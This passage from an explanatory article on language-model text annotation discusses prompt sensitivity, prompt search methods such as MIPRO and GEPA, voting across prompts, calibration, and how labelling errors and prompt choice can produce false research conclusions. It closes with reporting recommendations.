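| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.3 | 5.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.1 | 2.6 | 40.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.4 | 10.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23.5 | 1.8 | 5.1 |

The question mark often gave the worst results, perhaps because it turns an example's answer "B" into "B?", which looks like a guess. The larger Llama model was no steadier overall than the smaller one.

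Su and colleagues scored these four models by the probabilities of the options, a method that exaggerated differences between prompts in experiments by Hua and colleagues. Scoring can't be the only cause of the differences, because GPT-4o's MMLU scores, which were based on written answers, also ranged from 33.0% to 78.6%. But two separators, the question mark and the colon, account for most of that gap, and the lowest score without them was 61.0%. Su and colleagues also had to replace their first rule for extracting GPT-4o's answers because it failed, so some of the remaining variation may also come from unreadable replies.

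One of the two suggested remedies is to use a line break or an exclamation mark, which did best for the open models. This advice doesn't apply to GPT-4o, for which the exclamation mark was the third-worst choice and the line break was below average.

The other remedy is to name the separator in a sentence before the examples. This raised Qwen's average on MMLU from 49.7% to 63.9%, and the larger Llama's on CommonsenseQA from 52.2% to 77.8%. On CommonsenseQA, the new sentence also described the material as multiple-choice questions with answers, which may itself have helped. Naming the separator didn't reliably make the choice of separator matter less. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between separators on CommonsenseQA grew from 29 points to 46, because some separators gained much more than others.

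Multiple-choice tests resemble classification because the model picks from a short list of letters. But the letters stand for different answers in each question, so the examples show the format and almost nothing about the categories. Su and colleagues also ran two real classification tasks, one of them the bank queries with 77 categories. There, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B ranged from about 20% to 80%, depending on whether a space or a line break separated the examples.

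That result is closer to annotation, but the researchers replaced the category names with codes such as "class_00". The model could learn what a code meant only from the examples, and when only a space separates them, it is hard to see which code belongs to which query. The effect should be smaller with meaningful label words and definitions, which give a model other information to use. Few researchers would separate examples with a single space anyway, and a line break avoids the worst of these results.

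### Where the examples go

Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, moved an unchanged block of five examples around the prompt. They tested ten open chat models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. On MMLU, the average accuracy was:

| Position of the examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Start of the system prompt | 68.9% |
| End of the system prompt | 69.5% |
| Start of the user message, before the question | 68.7% |
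| End of the user message, after the question | 45.2% |
| No examples | 33.6% |

The three positions before the question did about equally well. When the examples come last, the prompt ends with a question that already has an answer, and a model can easily lose track of which question to answer. The score without examples is suspiciously low, since even the base version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 52.7% with most of Pecher and colleagues' minimal prompts. Some models probably gave replies that the program couldn't read, so the examples helped partly by showing the answer format.

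More individual labels changed than one would expect from the averages. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, moving the examples from the user message to the start of the system prompt changed over 20% of the labels from a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and under 10% of those from the 70-billion-parameter version. On AG News, the smallest model, Qwen 1.5B, changed up to 45.5% of its labels when the examples were moved.

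Many chat services also let each example be written as a past exchange, with the review as a user message and its label as the model's reply. The system's own markers separate the messages, so it is clear where each example ends, and each label appears exactly where the model's answer will go. But the model may treat the labels as its own earlier judgments and give answers consistent with them, even when they are wrong.

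Cobbina and Zhou always kept the examples in one block, as did Su and colleagues, so their results don't show whether one block works better than separate messages. The better arrangement may depend on the scoring method. Pecher and colleagues found that chat formatting improved accuracy when the model wrote its answer but lowered it under label-token scoring. A researcher who switches from one block to separate messages should therefore treat the new version as a different prompt and check both its accuracy and its agreement with the old labels.

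## Rewriting, selecting and combining prompts

Researchers rarely use the first prompt they write. They may try several and keep the best, have software search for a better one, or run several prompts and combine the labels. All three can improve the results, but researchers can also end up choosing a prompt because it scored well by luck or gave the answer they hoped for.

### Rewriting against a development set

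To compare prompts, a researcher needs a development set, a sample of texts that people have already labelled. The researcher usually runs the prompt on this set, reads the texts the model mislabelled, changes the instruction or a definition, and runs it again. The errors are often more useful than the score because they can show what to change. If the model mislabels the thin-plot review and every other review that complains before recommending the film, the definition probably needs a sentence about reservations. If the errors have nothing in common, another rewrite is less likely to help.

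The winning prompt's score on the development set is usually too high. Suppose that 20 prompts would each label 80% of all film reviews correctly. On 100 reviews, chance moves each score up or down, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If *a* is the true accuracy, *n* the number of texts and *ρ* the correlation between two prompts' results on the same text, the best score averages about

$$a+c\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

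where *c* depends on the number of prompts and is 1.16 for five, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. With 20 unrelated prompts, the winner would score about 87.5%, though it is no better than the others. Real prompts tend to fail on the same texts, which reduces the excess. With a correlation of 0.75, the winner would score about 83.7%.

On new reviews, the winning prompt would average 80% again. The researcher therefore needs a test set of labelled texts that played no part in writing or choosing the prompt. The score on the test set still varies by chance, but it is as likely to be too low as too high. The test set works only once, because a researcher who reads the errors on it and rewrites the prompt is using it as a second development set.

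### Automatic search

Software can do the rewriting by having one language model write prompts for another. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, by Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), introduced a method called MIPRO, which searches for an instruction and a set of examples together:

1. Run the starting prompt on training texts and keep the correct replies, with any reasoning, as possible examples.
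2. Have a model write candidate instructions from a summary of the data and some of those examples.
3. Combine one instruction with one set of examples and score the result on a small random batch of training texts.
4. Use the scores so far to predict which combinations will do well, and try one of those next.
5. At intervals, score the most promising combinations on all the training texts. When the planned number of trials is over, return the best.

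GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) present in *GEPA*, works more like a person reading the errors:

1. Divide the labelled texts into a feedback set and a validation set, and start with one simple prompt.
2. Pick a prompt from those found so far and run it on a few texts from the feedback set.
3. Show a model the prompt, the replies, the scores and any written comments on the errors, and have it revise the prompt.
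4. Run the revised prompt on the same few texts. If it scores higher than before, keep it and score it on the validation set.
5. Repeat until the budget of model runs is spent, then return the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

In step 2, GEPA doesn't always pick the prompt with the best average score. A prompt that does best on even one validation text can remain a candidate, so a version that handles sarcasm well may be kept despite a poor overall score. On four tasks with the small model Qwen3 8B, this rule gained 12.4 points over the starting prompts, compared with 6.1 for always revising the current best prompt.

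Both methods return the highest of many noisy scores, so they need a separate test set just as manual rewriting does. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues report accuracy on both training and test items for Llama 3 8B, averaged over five runs:

| Task | Starting prompt, training / test | Search for examples only, training / test | MIPRO, training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (type of flower from its measurements) | 46.4 / 40.9 | 95.2 / 94.1 | 98.4 / 88.6 |
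| Heart Disease (yes or no from patient data) | 23.3 / 26.8 | 78.4 / 79.2 | 75.2 / 74.2 |
| ScoNe (inference with nested negation) | 57.0 / 69.1 | 74.9 / 75.4 | 74.6 / 79.4 |

On Iris, MIPRO had the best training score but scored 5.5 points lower on the test flowers than the simpler search for examples. On ScoNe, MIPRO scored higher on the test than in training, but the test items were evidently easier, since the starting prompt also did better on them. MIPRO's gain over the starting prompt shrank from 17.6 points in training to 10.3 on the test.

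The very large gain on Heart Disease is partly due to the low starting accuracy of 26.8%. This is far below a coin toss, so the starting prompt may often have produced replies that the program couldn't read. Searching for a better instruction without examples didn't raise accuracy, which was 25.8%. The researchers suggest that the starting instruction gave no criteria for the diagnosis and that the search couldn't infer them.

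### When the search is a coin flip

In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six prompt search methods three times on each of four tasks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. Every method had 20 training questions and tried about 100 prompts. On 100 test questions, 49% of the 72 resulting prompts scored below a plain zero-shot prompt.

The coin-flip figure combines tasks with different results. On HelpSteer2, a task of rating answers against a rubric, all six methods beat the zero-shot prompt on average, and the best raised the score from 68.0 to 74.8. If every HelpSteer2 run improved the score, about 65% of the runs on the other three tasks must have lowered it. Those losses averaged less than one point.

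HelpSteer2 required JSON output, which Haiku could produce but didn't by default. The other three tasks accepted ordinary prose, so they had no such format problem to correct. Likewise, when a classification prompt already lists the labels and specifies the reply format, a search can help mainly by finding better definitions or examples. This is an inference, because none of the four tasks was classification with a fixed label set.

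Before a full search, Zhang and colleagues recommend trying 10 to 20 prompts on 20 questions and continuing only if the best gains more than two points. This threshold makes little sense for classification accuracy, because each of 20 texts is worth five points. Any improvement would pass, and the best of 20 prompts will often get one more text right by luck.

Other results are much more favorable. GPT-4.1 Mini's average score on six tasks rose from 53.0 to 65.2 with GEPA and to 58.7 with a later version of MIPRO. Prompts that GEPA had written for Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points. The tasks included multi-step question answering and mathematics, where a prompt can explain a procedure that the starting prompt left out. But the later version of MIPRO lowered three of Qwen3 8B's six scores.

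Differences in the amount of data and computation probably explain part of the disagreement. For Qwen3 8B, GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051 model runs per task, most of them to score prompts on the validation set. *MAGE* (2026) found that with only 30 training examples, well-designed fixed prompts beat every method it tested that revises prompts in response to errors. A researcher with a few dozen labelled texts may do better to work on the codebook than to run a prompt search, but with several hundred, a search is worth trying. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) shows a reasonable way to divide them. It uses half of 100 to 300 examples to find errors and the other half to choose among revisions, with a separate test set for the final score.

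A search can also change many answers while producing only a small gain. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) counted the answers that went from wrong to right and those that went from right to wrong. In five of nine combinations of task and model, the total number of changes was at least five times the net change. In one case, 17 answers changed, for a net change of one.

Agrawal and colleagues also ran their search in reverse, looking for a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail. Adding irrelevant facts about honey and dolphins to the instructions cut its accuracy on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%. The drop came mainly from a broken reply format, as most replies ended with the placeholder for the final answer, copied from the instructions, instead of a number.

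### Voting across prompts

Instead of choosing one prompt, a researcher can run several and give each text the label that most of them return. Suppose three prompts each label eight of ten film reviews correctly, with two possible labels. The vote's accuracy depends on which reviews they get wrong:

| Pattern of errors | Prompt A wrong on | Prompt B wrong on | Prompt C wrong on | Accuracy of the vote |
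|---|---|---|---|---|
| All different | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | 5, 6 | 100% |
| All shared | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 80% |
| Shared by two prompts at a time | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 1, 3 | 70% |

When the errors are all different, two correct prompts outvote the wrong one every time. When all three prompts share the same errors, the vote repeats them. In the last case, two prompts are wrong on each of reviews 1, 2 and 3, so the vote does worse than any single prompt. If errors were independent, three prompts with accuracy *a* would give

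$$P(\text{vote correct})=a^3+3a^2(1-a)$$

which is 89.6% when *a* is 0.8. Prompts for the same model usually fall short of this because they share many errors.

Voting helps with texts whose labels change with the wording of the prompt, and it made Liu's question-type labels much more consistent. It can't correct a mistaken definition that appears in every prompt. If "positive" is defined as praise for a film's craft in all three prompts, the model will probably label the thin-plot review negative each time.

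*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) contains an example of an error shared by every prompt. The model Mistral labelled between 37.1% and 53.9% of a set of texts as opposed to abortion, depending on the prompt, but the correct figure was 67.5%. Since every prompt undercounted opposition, a vote among them would probably have undercounted it too.

One way to get more varied prompts is to search for them as a group. *C-Evolve* (2025) scores a set of prompts by their combined answer, so the search can keep a prompt that corrects the others' errors even if it is not the best alone. A separate test set is still necessary, because the search can overfit to the development texts, as it can with a single prompt.

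### Five methods on 52 tasks

The broadest comparison of ways to make labels less sensitive to layout is Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues' *When Punctuation Matters* (2025). It used 33 classification and 19 multiple-choice tasks, with 1,000 texts from each, and eight open models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers varied the capitals, spacing, separators and numbering in the prompts but kept the wording the same. The baseline was an ordinary prompt with two labelled examples. They compared it with five methods:

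| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batch calibration | Corrects each label's probability by its average over a batch of texts | Higher accuracy on all eight models, smaller spread on six |
| Template ensembles | Average the label probabilities over several layouts | Smaller spread on four models, but lower accuracy |
| Sensitivity-aware decoding | Penalizes labels whose probability changes when random tokens in the input change | Ranked last in overall performance |
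| Further training on varied layouts | Adjusts a small set of added weights | Much higher accuracy, but smaller spread on only one model |
| The same, with a penalty for inconsistent answers | Also trains the model to answer alike under two layouts | Lower accuracy and larger spread than without the penalty |

Batch calibration held up best, but only while the categories were about equally common. When the researchers cut the datasets so that one category made up 90% of the texts, batch calibration did worse than the ordinary two-example prompt, as expected, since it treats uneven averages as bias. Further training still ranked first, but it needs labelled texts, and training on a different dataset left accuracy below the baseline.

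Averaging probabilities failed because one bad layout can outweigh several good ones. For example, if two layouts give the correct label a probability of 0.60 and a third gives it 0.01, the average is about 0.40, so with two labels, averaging selects the wrong label. A majority vote would select the correct label because two of the three layouts give it the higher probability.

Seleznyov and colleagues tested that kind of vote on ten of the tasks with GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3. The average accuracy spread between layouts fell from 3.2 points to 1.8 for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3, and average accuracy rose by 0.1 points for both. The spread fell in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and task. They never compared voting with averaging on the same models, so the advantage of voting over averaging is plausible but not established. These two models also had much less spread to reduce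 than Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, which had spreads of 16.1 and 19.0 points on the same tasks.

Seleznyov and colleagues advise scoring by label probabilities where possible, because written answers varied more. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation across layouts was about 16 points with written answers and 1.5 with probabilities. Hua and colleagues found that written answers varied less. The results probably differ because the written replies were scored differently. Seleznyov and colleagues accepted only an exact match with the correct answer, while Hua and colleagues had a judging model interpret the reply. Seleznyov and colleagues also included two labelled examples in every prompt, which may have made label probabilities more reliable by showing that a label comes next.

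### From wrong labels to wrong conclusions

Even very accurate labels can mislead if the errors are related to what the researcher is studying. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that a model with 95% accuracy can still bias an estimate by any amount in this way. Suppose 20% of posts are hostile in each of two groups of 1,000. A model wrongly flags 50 harmless posts in the first group and misses 50 hostile posts in the second. It is 95% accurate in both groups, but it reports hostility rates of 25% and 15%. This difference is highly statistically significant, even though the true rates are equal.

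Baumann and colleagues measured how often such errors change a finding. They took 37 annotation tasks from 21 published datasets, wrote or collected five to seven prompts for each task, and ran them on 18 models at temperature 0, producing 13 million labels. Each of their 2,361 hypotheses concerned a difference between two groups of texts. A hypothesis might be, for example, that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

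For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression once with human labels and once with a model's labels. They counted the model's result as wrong if it found a significant difference where the human labels didn't (a false positive), missed one that they did find, or found one in the opposite direction. The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels:

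$$\text{risk}=\frac{1}{2}\bigl(\text{false positives}+\text{missed effects}+\text{reversed effects}\bigr)$$

Some of the results, in percent, were:

| Source of labels | Overall risk | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.2 | 26.3 | 31.7 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.6 | 25.7 | 32.4 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 29.3 | 37.0 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.3 | 25.8 | 59.1 | 15.7 |
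| Random labels | 52.6 | 8.0 | 93.0 | 4.3 |

The smallest models did hardly better than random labels. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for detecting humor to over 65% for some tasks on ideology and framing. On one task, even labels with an F1 of 0.96 led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time. When a model's labels did reveal a real effect, the estimated size was off by about 40% or more on average.

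Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. If the human labels give a *p*-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, this counts as a missed effect, although the two results are nearly the same. False positives came close to 70% when the human result was near the 0.05 threshold, but errors were also common far from it.

The models date from 2025 or earlier, and their replies were limited to 20 tokens, too short for them to reason before answering. The strongest models of late 2026 may do better, but the example of the two groups shows that accuracy alone wouldn't guarantee an improvement.

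#### How prompt choice can matter so much and so little

Baumann and colleagues also tested whether a dishonest researcher could produce a false finding by choosing the model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. But in their statistical analysis of what predicts wrong conclusions, the choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variance.

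The first figure depends on the most misleading combination, while the second depends on averages. Suppose two prompts each give the wrong conclusion for 30 of 100 hypotheses, with no overlap. Both prompts have the same average risk, so knowing which one a researcher used doesn't help predict the risk. But a researcher who can run both and report either one can get a wrong result for 60 of the hypotheses.

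Trying more combinations of model and prompt makes a false positive more likely. The average false-positive rate across the 18 models was about 29%. At that rate, ten independent tries would produce at least one false positive 97% of the time. The experiment allowed at least 90 combinations per hypothesis, but the figure was only 94.4% because different models and prompts often produce the same errors. With only the seven best models, it was 69.7%.

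The figure of less than 1% also covers only whether the prompt contained examples and whether it was detailed or brief, not its exact wording. A better prompt would reduce the risk mainly by raising the F1 score, but the analysis controlled for that score, so the figure leaves out this effect. All the factors together explained only 15% of the variation in wrong conclusions. The result is good evidence that adding detail or examples doesn't make a study safe from wrong conclusions, but it doesn't show that two wordings lead to the same finding.

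Nor does the 94.4% show what a researcher could do with wording alone, since it also includes switching between models of very different quality.

### What human labels can fix

Baumann and colleagues tested several ways of using a small number of human labels to prevent wrong conclusions:

| Remedy | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use 100 human labels and no model labels | False positives fall to about 10% | A small sample misses many real effects |
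| Use 1,000 human labels and no model labels | Overall risk falls to about 20%, the lowest of any remedy | Ten times as much human labelling |
| Replace the model's labels with human ones where available | Fewer missed effects than with the other remedies | False positives stay at 30–38% |
| Correct the estimate statistically | False positives can fall to the intended 5% with 100 human labels | Up to 60 points more missed effects than without the correction |
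| Use human labels to choose the best model | Risk about 4 points lower than with GPT-4o every time | Every candidate model has to label the sample |

The statistical corrections use the human labels to estimate the model's errors. In the simplest case, a researcher wants to know what share of *N* posts is unsafe. The model labels all of them, and people also label a random sample of *n*. If *ŷ* is the model's label and *y* the human one, with 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, the corrected share is

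$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat y_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in\text{sample}}(y_i-\hat y_i)$$

Suppose the model flags 20% of all posts as unsafe. In a sample of 100, it flags 24 and people flag 18, so it overcounts by 6 percentage points, and the corrected share is 14%. The human labels alone would have given 18%, but the model flags a larger share of the sample than of all posts, and the correction adjusts for that.

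The correction removes the bias on average, but it adds uncertainty because it is based on only 100 posts. It gives a more precise answer than the human labels alone only if the model is accurate enough. The model has to be wrong on fewer than about 25% of all posts for a category that covers half of them, and on fewer than about 3% for a category that covers 3%. This helps explain why human labels alone did so well in the comparison.

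One of the two methods that Baumann and colleagues tested, design-based supervised learning, applies the same idea to regressions. The other, confidence-driven inference, has people label more of the texts that the model is likely to get wrong, weights those texts to correct for the oversampling, and estimates how much to rely on the model's labels. Both methods require each text's probability of being in the human sample, so the correction fails if a researcher hand-picks difficult texts.

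### Later replies

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes that researchers publish their prompt and analysis plan in advance and commit to running them on the next suitable model, since nobody can try out prompts on a model that doesn't exist yet. The study followed its own plan with seven setups that had produced a false result on an earlier model, and in six of them the false result disappeared on the new one. Seven setups is a small sample, and the plan only stops researchers from picking a convenient result, so a prompt chosen honestly can still give a false positive by accident.

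Nakamura and colleagues are more optimistic about the labels themselves. In their study, recent models agreed with human coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other, and models and people disagreed mostly on the same texts. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which annotators disagreed, and found that the risk of a wrong conclusion was unrelated to human agreement. These findings are compatible because a model can match people as often as another person would and still make errors that are skewed toward one group.

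Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range when the right label for some items is unclear. In the simplest version, if 300 of 1,000 posts are clearly hostile and another 100 could be labeled either way, the hostile share is between 30% and 40%. A conclusion that holds across the whole range doesn't depend on how the prompt leads the model to label the unclear posts.

The blog post *Language Model Hacking* calls Baumann and colleagues' results extremely useful but says they leave some questions open. It also mentions a second paper, in which Eddie Yang, Yaosheng Xu and others likewise conclude that researchers have considerable room to produce the finding they want.

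### What to report about the prompts

In a review of 93 papers about using language models for annotation, Baumann and colleagues found that 85 recommended it at least under some conditions, but more than half of those ignored validation. A reader can judge the labels in a study only if it reports:

- the complete prompt, including the system prompt, definitions, label list, examples in their original order, and any schema
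- the exact model version, the dates of the runs, the temperature and the reasoning setting
- the rule for extracting labels, the number of unreadable replies under each prompt, and how the study counted them
- every prompt and model the researchers tried, and how they chose the final one
- the size of the development and test sets, who labelled them, and the F1 score for each category on the test set
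- the agreement rate with at least one equivalent rewording, next to the repeat agreement
- the main finding under each reasonable prompt, with its effect size and uncertainty

The last item matters most when the labels feed into a further analysis. In a multiverse analysis, researchers run every reasonable combination of choices and show all the results. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) did this for a published study of political texts, with the choices fixed in advance. One of the language models failed completely in 36 cases, while an older, simpler kind of classifier performed well and would probably have been enough for the study's conclusions. Including such a classifier in the comparison takes little work if the researcher already has labelled texts.

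A full multiverse analysis can be expensive, so *Two Wrongs, No Right* suggests comparing at least two combinations of model and prompt. The two should use different models if possible, because each model has its own pattern of errors and can therefore give a different regression estimate (*Benchmark Illusion*, 2026). If the results differ, the study should report both instead of picking the more accurate prompt after seeing which finding it supports.

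Even a complete report may not let others rerun the labelling, because companies regularly withdraw old models, a problem that Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024) raise in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* Fang and colleagues focus on open models, which researchers can run on their own computers and can still use later if they keep a copy. With a hosted model, the researcher should publish the raw replies and extracted labels alongside the human labels, so that others can check the scoring and repeat the analysis after the model is gone.
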